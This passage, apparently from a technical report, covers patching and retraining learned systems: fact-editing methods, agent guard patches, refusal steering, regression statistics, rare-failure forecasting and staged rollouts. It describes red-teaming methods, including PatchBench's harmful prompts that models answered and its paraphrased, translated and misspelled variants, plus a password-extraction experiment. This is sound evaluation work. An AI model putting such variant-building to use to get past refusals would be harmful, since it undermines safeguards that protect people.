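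The module has 17.3 million weights, or 0.52% of the whole model. Yu and colleagues don't report how the patched model did on the other 46 tasks the original had learned, so whether the null route protects those tasks is untested. Developers also patch language models by correcting their internal numbers, and *PatchBench* (2026) provides confirmed failures for testing such patches.

### Editing stored facts

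Some patches change a few of the model's weights directly. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact in a language model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They had found that recalling a fact depends mostly on a few layers in the middle of the model. Each of these layers works like a lookup table. The subject of the sentence produces a list of numbers k, the key, and the layer's weights W turn it into a value W × k, which contains the fact.

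To make key k₁ produce a new value v₁, ROME adds a small change to W. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give it in simplified form as

change to W = (v₁ − W × k₁) × k₁ᵀ / (k₁ · k₁)

For k₁, the output is exactly v₁. The output for any other key k also shifts, by (k₁ · k)/(k₁ · k₁) times the same change, so an edit disturbs every fact whose key overlaps with the edited one. MEMIT (2023) edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With both methods, the disturbances add up over repeated edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that LLaMA models collapsed on general tests after 100 sequential medical edits with MEMIT.

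AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, was designed to prevent this. It takes a sample of knowledge to protect, finds the directions that the protected keys don't use, and restricts the edit to those directions. A layer with two-number keys shows the effect. Suppose the edited fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the protected fact has (1, 0). AlphaEdit may then use only the second number. Leaving out its other terms, each key moves by the following share of the intended change:

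| Fact | ROME | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited, (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Protected, (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Not in the protected sample, (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The edit leaves the protected fact unchanged, but it changes the fact missing from the sample more than ROME did, because the whole edit now has to fit into the direction that the missing fact uses. In a real model, the protection is only approximate, since AlphaEdit estimates the free directions from a limited sample. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), earlier work has measured how edits leak into protected knowledge and how the leak grows with each edit.

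AlphaEdit still outlasts the older methods. In *Beyond Memorization*, it preserved most general abilities after the same 100 medical edits. Suresh and Hariharan used it to make 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. The model then favored the new answer over the old one 99% of the time, but its score on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89% to 69%. After 5,000 edits, all four models in their longer test favored the new answer only about 49% of the time, no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. GPT-J largely recovered between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan can't explain why.

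The method's success also depends on the model and on the protected sample. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because those models arrange their layers differently. In *Moir* (2026), Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores fell to nearly zero when the sample came from Wikipedia, the usual source, but stayed close to normal with a different sample.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score fell to chance, although the edits still tested as 100% successful. Anand used a fifth of the usual number of text samples to save computing time, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection.

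The usual tests exaggerate the success of single edits too. They feed the model the correct answer word by word as it responds and cut off the output at the right length. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models on real questions without this help. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in sequence, it was about 10%.

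### Deciding when the patch should act

A patch with too narrow a condition misses variants of the failure, and one with too broad a condition causes regressions. If a failure and a regression are equally bad, the net gain per situation is

p × c − (1 − p) × f

If 1 in 10,000 situations belongs to the failure class and a patch corrects 80% of those, the patch does more harm than good once it breaks something in more than about 1 in 12,500 of all other situations. The condition that triggers the patch therefore has to be more precise when the failure is rarer.

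GRACE stores corrections in an added memory, but its condition for applying them is too narrow. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B with the usual lenient scoring. When they put an instruction in front of each question, GRACE's success rate fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

Edits made with ROME and its successors tend to take effect where they shouldn't. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made edits such as changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English, then tested them with negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one dataset, Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and to 73.1% of negated ones, where it contradicts the edit. The other eight methods they tested did about the same. The edits seem to have tied the name to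 the new word largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. But the effect varied greatly between datasets, and on another one the same model gave the new answer to only 4.2% of negated prompts. Unedited language models also mishandle negation, which may explain part of the effect.

Shao and colleagues describe patches of both kinds. In one batch of ten shopping tasks, the agent often bought a suitable product before choosing a required option. Harness-R1 wrote a guard that acts only when the agent is about to buy, and blocks the purchase if the price is over budget or a required option is missing. Asked for a black-brown hairpiece under $40, the agent again tried to buy one without choosing a colour. The guard blocked the purchase, and the agent then selected the colour and bought the hairpiece. With the guard, the agent fully succeeded on five of the ten tasks, up from two, and those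 five included both of the earlier successes.

Of the 39 valid patches that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for household tasks, 21 lowered the agent's success and 12 raised it. For one batch of tasks, it wrote a patch that guessed which stage the agent had reached and forced the agent's next action. When a task involved two objects, the patch made the agent put down the first before it had collected the second. Success fell from seven tasks out of ten to none.

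The purchase guard worked better partly because the program could read the price and selected options exactly. When the guard blocked a purchase, the agent just had to choose again, so a mistaken block would waste one step. The Gemini patch relied on an uncertain estimate and overrode the agent's decision. When a program can't check a condition exactly, a hint or a request to reconsider is therefore safer than a forced action.

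FailPatch learns its condition from examples of normal and failing states, much as a chatbot can be taught when to refuse with paired prompts. But those states are hard to tell apart. A simple classifier given the same internal numbers had a balanced accuracy of 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the null route lowered average success from 60.5% to 56.5%. Average success also fell to 57.25% when the threshold of 0.1 was doubled, and to 58.5% when it was halved. These differences are at most 16 trials in 400, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about the best threshold.

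### How patches interact

Small error rates accumulate as a team adds patches. If each of 50 filters wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block about 4.9% of those requests (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Fifty patches also form 1,225 pairs, any of which may conflict. For example, one rule may keep a car moving through a junction while another requires it to stop for a person at the kerb.

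Even parts of a single patch can conflict. One Harness-R1 patch for household tasks raised success from one task in ten to six in ten, but in a task with two objects the agent kept switching between the patch's advice on where to go and its advice on what to put down. Harness-R1 writes a new patch for each batch and keeps none from earlier batches, so Shao and colleagues' results don't show how patches would interact over months of use.

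Weight edits interact even when each seems harmless by itself. Anand measured how clearly edited models distinguished documents they should rely on from those they should not, on unedited facts. MEMIT changed five layers. Together, these changes reduced the spread of the model's judgements by 38%, but any one alone changed it by at most 3%, so testing each separately would have missed the problem. After the MEMIT edits, accuracy on questions with conflicting documents fell from 59.2% to 45.4%, while the MMLU score fell only from 62.75% to 60.5%.

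*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation for why long sequences of edits damage a model. Over the course of 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, the directions in which the model's weights act most strongly gradually rotated, and its general ability collapsed as they did so.

Patches also become harder to remove as they accumulate. Each weight edit builds on weights that earlier edits changed, so undoing an old edit can break later ones. A rule outside the model is easy to delete only if someone still knows which failure it was meant to fix and which other rules depend on it.

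### When retraining is better

Shao and colleagues compared patching with fine-tuning the same agent on 2,515 of its successful runs. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Web shopping | Household tasks | Databases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 40.6% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Patched | 42.2% | 53.2% | 65.3% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 42.6% | 71.2% | 63.7% | 59.2% |
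| Fine-tuned, then patched | 43.0% | 84.0% | 65.7% | 64.2% |

The comparison is biased towards the patches, because the engineer wrote them from failures on the same tasks that the team then used to score them. Even so, fine-tuning did far better on household tasks and about as well on the other two. The patches probably matched fine-tuning on shopping because many failures there came from one skipped step, which a guard can catch. When the team disabled the checks that ran before each action, the whole gain in shopping disappeared. Household tasks require a long series of correct decisions, and a guard can't supply a skill that the agent lacks. The purchase guard also couldn't help an agent that had already chosen the wrong product.

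For the robot model, FailPatch did better than fine-tuning all the weights, which reached 52.75%, and it took 3.1 hours of training instead of 11.2. But fine-tuning used only successful demonstrations, while FailPatch also used failures, so FailPatch's better result may not come from leaving the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which also used failures, reached 55.75% after 20.8 hours.

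Retraining makes more sense when the failure takes too many forms for a patch to cover, when the model lacks a skill, or when patches start to conflict. A patch is most useful for a narrow, well-understood failure that can't wait for the next training run. Until then, the team can record each case where the patch acts, check it and add it to the training data. After retraining, they should test the model with the patch switched off, because a correction written for the old model's mistakes may be unnecessary or harmful in the new one.

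## How can a team tell that a fix worked and broke nothing else?

After retraining or patching a system, a team has to show that the failure is gone and that nothing else has got worse. Ordinary tests are poor at showing either, because a rare failure seldom turns up in a random test and a few regressions barely change an average score.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each test, independently of the other tests. The chance that n tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high enough to make that chance less than 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so the team can reject such values of p with 95% confidence. The highest value it can't reject satisfies

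(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a team needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 times. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a medical paper, takes the rule from work that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. It recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because no patient has yet had a complication.

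A system that meets the target can easily fail at least once during testing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 300,000, a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 474,000 tests in total. The team also can't repair that one failure and count the other 299,999 tests towards the repaired version, because the repair may have changed the system's behaviour in those cases too.

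The tests must also be independent, so a hundred frames of one fallen rider count as roughly one test.

Testing only scenes from the failure class takes far fewer scenes than testing at random. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a fallen rider, and the repaired car handles 300 varied scenes of this kind without a failure. Its failure rate in such scenes is then below 1%, so these failures affect less than one scene in a million overall. Showing the same with randomly drawn scenes would take three million. This method works only if the team knows roughly how common fallen riders are and if its test scenes resemble real ones. It also doesn't detect regressions in other scenes.

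The rule gives a pessimistic limit, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose that a team runs 300 tests on each of ten equally common failure classes and sees no failures. The limit for each class is 1%, so the average of the limits is also 1%. But the 3,000 tests together show that the average failure rate is below about 0.1%. Comparing limits can also mislead. If one class has a limit of 1% and another 0.1%, the difference may only mean that the team ran ten times as many tests on the second class.

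### How many tests a comparison needs

To find regressions, a team has to compare the new version with the old one. Suppose that accuracy on ordinary requests falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. The fall looks tiny, but the number of errors has doubled. If the team tests each version on its own random sample, the standard formula for the number of tests per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

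Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the old and new versions, 0.001 and 0.002. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm, in either direction, to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (a power of 80%). The result is about 23,500 tests per version, in which the old version would make about 23 errors and the new one about 47.

The team needs fewer tests if it runs both versions on the same cases, because it can then ignore every case on which they are both right or both wrong. The cases that matter are the flips, on which one version is right and the other wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores depends on how common flips are. The number of cases needed is then roughly

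n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of cases that flip / (change in accuracy)²

If the new version breaks 0.1% of cases and fixes none, the team needs about 7,800 cases to detect the drop in accuracy. If it breaks 0.15% and fixes 0.05%, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the team needs about 15,700.

### Regressions that an average hides

Suppose a team tests two versions of a system on the same 10,000 cases. The new version fixes 200 of the old one's errors but fails 150 cases that the old one got right. The score rises by 50 cases, or 0.5 percentage points, and the team can't see the 150 regressions from the score alone. If the new version had failed 200 such cases instead of 150, the two scores would be identical.

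Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, named such regressions negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, which is 1.5% in the example. They found that flips are common even between models with the same design and data. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% but disagreed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one model with the other breaks about 5.2% of all cases without improving the score.

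Yan and colleagues also reduced negative flips by penalizing changes in the model's outputs, with a larger penalty wherever the old model was right. For two training runs of the same small network, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rate stayed at about 30%.

The standard test for paired results is McNemar's, from 1947. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with an example of 20 cases, in which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The test ignores the 11 cases on which the two methods agree. If neither method were better, each of the other nine would be as likely to be a fix as a break. Nine coin tosses split eight to one or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so the gain is probably real.

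With many flips, the team can use an approximation, where f is the number of fixes and b the number of breaks:

(f − b)² / (f + b)

McNemar's test compares two versions on the same examples by squaring the difference between the number of fixes and the number of breaks, then dividing by their sum. If neither version is better, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. For 200 fixes and 150 breaks, it is 50²/350, or about 7.1, and a value that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. On 10,000 examples, those changes could raise accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5%. If the team compared these two scores as though they came from separate samples, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time, and the team might dismiss a real gain.

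Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided form of the test to check whether a model got worse after engineers made it more efficient. A compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original over several benchmarks. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 59,000 tests. The method could also detect a fall of 0.3 points.

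A significant gain doesn't make the 150 negative flips harmless, so the team still has to find out what caused them. Some may be noise. Kübler and colleagues explain that a language model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the computer processes a request together with others, because small rounding errors accumulate. This happens even when the model always chooses its most probable next word. A team can measure the noise by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs. If the team has retrained the model, the dose-test run that added no new examples shows how many flips come from retraining alone.

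It then helps to sort the negative flips by kind. If 150 flips are scattered over all subjects, they may just be the usual churn. If 40 of them involve cyclists, the fix has probably created a new failure class because of shared weights.

Newer models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on MBPP, a set of 500 programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and each new version failed 17 to 40 of those its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered "howler monkey".

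The number of regressions also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether search results are relevant. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini gave a regression rate of 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. A team should therefore test a new version with the prompt its product uses.

Only flips, the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, show which version is better, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping cases that are unlikely to flip. They cut one large benchmark by almost half and kept most of the flips. This saves money if a team only needs to know whether the average has fallen, but it is risky when looking for rare regressions, because the team has to guess beforehand which cases a fix might break.

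Sheng and Lu's results suggest that such guesses can be poor. They ranked the old model's correct answers by its confidence in them, then checked whether the low-confidence ones were more likely to flip, meaning to become wrong after an update. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a flipped answer ranked as less confident than an unflipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Each update caused only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval, so those figures are imprecise. Still, a team that tested only the cases where its old model had low confidence would probably miss many regressions in code.

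### Testing close to the failure

A fix is most likely to cause regressions in cases that resemble the failure, and a general test may contain hardly any of those. *PatchBench* therefore tests each patch on prompts close to the failure it targets. To collect these failures, it put 15,314 harmful requests to eight open language models. A classifier kept 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the user had asked. *PatchBench* ranked these by harmfulness and, after a manual check of the worst ones, selected 50 failures for each model, 400 in all.

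Another language model then wrote 29 neighbours for each failing prompt. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and versions with spelling mistakes. Five are harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, and the other five are harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words. Each patch gets two scores:

- the correction score, the share of harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the patched model refuses;
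- the preservation score, the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse.

The developers tested four kinds of activation steering, which patches the model by changing its internal numbers while it responds, to push it towards a refusal. AST applies the push to every prompt, while CAST applies it only when the internal numbers match a certain pattern. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push with an estimate of how harmful the prompt is. AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to leave ordinary prompts alone. Each cell in the table gives the correction score, the preservation score and the change in score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, in percentage points.

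| Patch | Qwen, 3 billion weights | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 / −4.9 | 73.2 / 95.8 / −10.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 / −2.5 | 65.8 / 94.8 / −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 / −2.5 | 77.2 / 96.0 / −11.9 | 88.5 / 65.3 / −5.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 / −4.0 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 / −20.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 / −21.6 | 88.4 / 47.8 / −6.2 | 87.1 / 28.4 / −17.2 |
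| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 / −3.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 / −1.2 | 81.5 / 70.8 / −0.1 | 58.5 / 76.8 / −0.5 |

Every patch made the model refuse far more harmful prompts. Unpatched, the models already refused 18% to 40% of these prompts, even though each had answered the original prompt. Small changes in wording can therefore affect whether a model fails, so a team that retests only the original prompt learns little about the fix.

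CAST shows most clearly how a general test can miss regressions. Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while its preservation score fell by 26.3. Gemma's scores fell by 0.52 and 22.0 points, respectively. Few of MMLU's multiple-choice questions resemble a harmful request.

General scores fell in most other cases. AST lowered the MMLU score by 6 to 22 points, a large enough drop to detect with a general test. AdaSteer had the reverse problem on Mistral, where it preserved 96.0% of the harmless neighbours but lowered the MMLU score by 11.9 points. A team that tested only the neighbours would have missed that damage, so teams need both kinds of test.

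Comparing the two kinds of harmless neighbour also helps to explain a regression. On Llama, AlphaSteer seldom refused harmless prompts that contained alarming words but often refused those with the same structure as a harmful request. The remedy would be to add harmless examples with that structure. On Gemma, CAST had more trouble with alarming words.

*PatchBench* counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success on a harmless prompt, so a patched model could give evasive or wrong answers and still score well. The refusal classifier agreed with a majority of human annotators on 92.6% of 202 answers. It missed refusals more often than it mislabeled other answers as refusals, so the true preservation scores may be slightly lower. These errors are too small to explain the drops on Llama and Gemma.

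The same design would suit other systems. For a car that has learned to brake for fallen riders, the neighbouring cases could include riders in different clothes and lighting, as well as rubbish bags, parked motorcycles and shadows.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A clean test of 1,000 prompts shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from such a test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. Because a language model's answers vary, a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Their forecast has six steps:

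1. Draw a sample of m prompts of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, calculate the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, ln(i/m).
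5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = a × ψ + b.
6. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which the team converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores thin out at a steady rate, so a team can extend the line beyond the data.

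Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.01% at the tenth-worst prompt and 1% at the worst. The value of −ln p then halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
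| 100,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.58 | 56% |

If the team had sampled each of the 1,000 prompts once, it would probably have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that causes a failure about a third of the times it is sampled.

Many prompts with a low elicitation probability can also add up to a high risk. Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one harmful answer in n prompts as

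1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the result is 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked their method on sets of up to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a specific harmful answer were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a more realistic test with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed 50%.

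A factor of ten is a wide margin. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of prompts can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues checked the method on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the original test, whereas the largest chatbots receive billions of prompts. They also assumed that users keep sending the same kinds of prompt, but people who try to break a chatbot's rules change their approach when an attempt fails.

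Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, find that fitting a line to only a few of the highest scores makes such forecasts too high on average in nearly all practical settings, which is the safer direction. They also explain that a forecast can be too low if the highest scores thin out more slowly than the line implies, and is likely to be too low if the test misses a rare kind of case in which the system does very badly.

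In one of their experiments, a program had to find its way across a small grid, and about 0.15% of all layouts were full of traps. The small test contained 0.15 such layouts on average, and the larger set, which stood in for deployment, contained about three. The small test would therefore contain none about 86% of the time, compared with about 5% for the larger set. When the small test contains none, the line describes only the easy layouts.

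In another experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. In an example from a simpler version of the experiment, the forecast probability that the worst prompt would reveal the password was equivalent to 35%, but the actual probability was 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. At each step, they randomly split a pool of cases into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, then change the weights to reduce the forecast's squared error. In early attempts, models often became more predictable by failing more, so the final method blocks any part of a training step that would make the system do worse on a case.

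The team compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning aimed at reducing the failures themselves. In the password game, the team's method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it less than 20-fold. The worst prompt was about equally unlikely to reveal the password after either method, but the team's method changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much. In the grid game, the two methods improved the raw forecast about equally, 14-fold and 15-fold. After a simple numerical correction to the forecasts, the gains were 52-fold and 26-fold.

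The experiments are a proof of concept. The main language model had only 0.6 billion weights, and the gain was smaller in a trial with an 8-billion-weight model. The training pools also contained the same kinds of rare cases as the final tests, with different passwords or layouts. A team can't include a kind of failure it doesn't know about in the training pool, so this kind of fine-tuning probably won't help with failures nobody has thought of.

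Forecasts may still help a team check a known repair. If the ten worst prompts in a failure class had elicitation probabilities of around 1% before the fix and 0.001% after it, the team can see an improvement that it would probably miss by only counting failures in 1,000 answers.

### Keeping a suite of past failures

Software engineers usually keep a test for every bug they have fixed and run all the tests on each new version. A team with a learned system can do the same for each class of failure, as Tesla did with its 126 clips of parked cars. Each class needs many variations, because a new version that passes all of only ten examples could still fail on as many as 26% of such cases. The suite also needs harmless cases that resemble the failures and a sample of ordinary use, all held out from training.

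As the suite grows, false alarms become more frequent. If a team tests 50 failure classes separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed. Accepting only 0.1% per class keeps the overall chance below 5%, but makes real regressions harder to detect. The team can compromise by using the 5% limit to flag classes, then retesting those classes on new examples.

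The program that runs the tests can cause apparent regressions. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check for learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop. The check runs each test in four configurations and flags any test that passes in fewer of them than before. The paper treats a flag as "a signal to inspect, not proof of a fault". The check's developers found that changing the test program could alter which tests passed, even with the same model weights. After such a change, a team should rerun the old model with the new test program before comparing it with the new model.

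The check records the result for each configuration as well as the total number of passes. If an update makes a test start failing in one configuration and start passing in another, the total stays the same and hides the regression, just as an average score does.

### Releasing a new version in stages

A test suite contains only situations that the team has recorded or imagined. To test a new version on other situations, the team can run it alongside the old one on the same live inputs, with only the old version's outputs taking effect. The software records every disagreement, and people decide which version was right.

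Both versions handle the same cases, so the results are paired, and each situation appears as often as it does in real use. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and runs the new version on a tenth of them. If the versions differ in an important way on 0.1% of those, reviewers have 1,000 disagreements to look at each day. For a chatbot, the team needs a person or another model to decide which differences matter, because two answers are almost never worded identically. Silent running can't reveal failures that both versions share.

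A recording also can't show what would have happened after the new version acted. If the new software would have steered slightly to the left, the recording still shows the road from the old software's path. Errors that build up over several steps, such as those DAgger was designed to correct, therefore remain hidden. The same applies to a recorded chatbot conversation, because the user would have replied differently to a different answer.

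The next step is a gradual rollout, in which the new version serves a small, randomly chosen share of users before the rest. Suppose that a fix has caused a serious regression in one request out of a million. By the rule of three, about three million requests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten million requests a day, that takes

- 30 days if 1% of requests go to the new version;
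- three days at 10%;
- about seven hours at 100%.

At any of these shares, that number of requests produces about three failures on average. A smaller share reduces the harm done while the team reacts. If engineers need a day to notice the regression and withdraw the new version, a full release produces about ten more failures in that time, and a 1% release produces 0.1. But rollouts often last only a few days, which is too short to find a one-in-a-million regression at a 1% share. Some faults have reached the public after a release passed its tests.

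Withdrawing a new version brings back the failures it fixed. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that going back to an older model can cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade did. A team that has to withdraw a fix should therefore expect users to notice, especially if they have come to rely on the new behaviour.

Sheng and Lu tried a compromise in which the new model answers most requests and the old one handles the 10% that seem most likely to flip. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes on the requests it received largely cancelled the benefit. Sheng and Lu also saw the results before choosing the signal that selects those requests, so a team using the method on a new update would probably do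 worse.

### Planning changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published guidance on planned changes to devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. According to the FDA (2024), a developer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. The guidance recommends that the plan describe

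- the changes that the developer intends to make;
- how it will develop, validate and implement them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan with the rest of the application, so the developer doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers. The agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025.

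For a tumour detector that often fails on images from one type of scanner, the plan might allow retraining on more of those images. It could set the lowest acceptable accuracy for that scanner and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy on all the others. Setting these limits in advance keeps the developer from choosing a test afterwards that makes the fix look good. However, a plan can cover unforeseen failures only if it describes the permitted retraining in fairly general terms, which makes the impact harder to assess beforehand.

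## Does a fix reach the whole failure class or only the cases seen?

A fix can pass every test on the situations that prompted it and still fail in a related one. A car that has learned to stop for fallen motorcyclists may still drive towards a fallen cyclist. Developers disagree about whether to repair each failure as it appears, which is quick, or to look for a condition that causes several failures and repair that. The second approach is harder, but it may prevent failures that nobody has seen yet.

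### Counting the rounds

NVIDIA argues for repairing the condition and supports its case with a simple model. A system starts with M situations in which it fails. In each round it encounters one of them at random, all equally likely. If it still fails there, the developers try to repair that situation and succeed with probability p. When r situations remain unrepaired, a round removes one with probability p × r/M, so the next success takes M/(p × r) rounds on average. Adding these waits together gives

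rounds = (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

The sum in brackets is the M-th harmonic number, which also appears in the solution to the coupon collector's problem. Suppose that the situations form K groups of equal size, each with a shared cause, and that a successful repair fixes a whole group. The same formula then applies with K in place of M, and p becomes the probability of repairing a whole group, which is presumably lower.

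With 1,000 situations and p = 0.5, repairing them one by one takes 2,000 × 7.485, or about 14,970 rounds. Repairing them in 100 groups with p = 0.1 takes 1,000 × 5.187, or about 5,190. The group method needs about a third as many rounds even though each attempt is only one-fifth as likely to succeed. It loses its advantage when its p falls below about 0.035.

That break-even point concerns only the time until the last failure is gone. A team may care more about how many failures remain along the way. After t rounds, the expected number is M × (1 − p/M)^t for one-by-one repair and M × (1 − p/K)^t for group repair:

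| Rounds | One by one, p = 0.5 | Groups, p = 0.1 | Groups, p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 607 | 368 | 670 |
| 2,000 | 368 | 135 | 449 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 7 | 135 |

At p = 0.04, group repair removes the last failure after about 12,970 rounds on average, sooner than one-by-one repair, but it has more failures left at every stage. Near the end, one-by-one repair usually has a few single failures left, while group repair has either none or a whole group of ten. In this example, group repair has fewer failures throughout only if p is above 0.05.

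The formula also overstates the difference in work. In most rounds the system encounters a situation it already handles, so there is nothing to repair. One-by-one repair takes about 2,000 attempts and group repair about 1,000, so group repair saves work only if each of its attempts takes less than twice as much work as a one-by-one attempt.

NVIDIA also calculates the backlog, the number of failures that developers know about but haven't managed to repair. In the model, they move on to the next failure after an unsuccessful attempt. With one-by-one repair and p = 0.5, the backlog peaks at about 250 of the 1,000 situations. With groups of ten, it peaks at about 68 if p = 0.33, one of the values that NVIDIA plots, but at about 230 if p = 0.1. The group method can therefore finish much sooner and still have nearly as large a peak backlog.

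### What the model leaves out

Some situations occur more often than others, which can favour either method. Suppose a group has one situation that occurs every 1,000 rounds and nine that each occur every 100,000. One-by-one repair with p = 0.5 takes an average of 200,000 rounds to fix any given one of the nine rare situations. Group repair with p = 0.1 fixes all ten in an average of about 9,200 rounds, because the common situation gives developers many more chances to attempt the repair. But if a few common situations cause most of the harm, one-by-one repair removes most of it early, and the remaining failures may not justify group repair.

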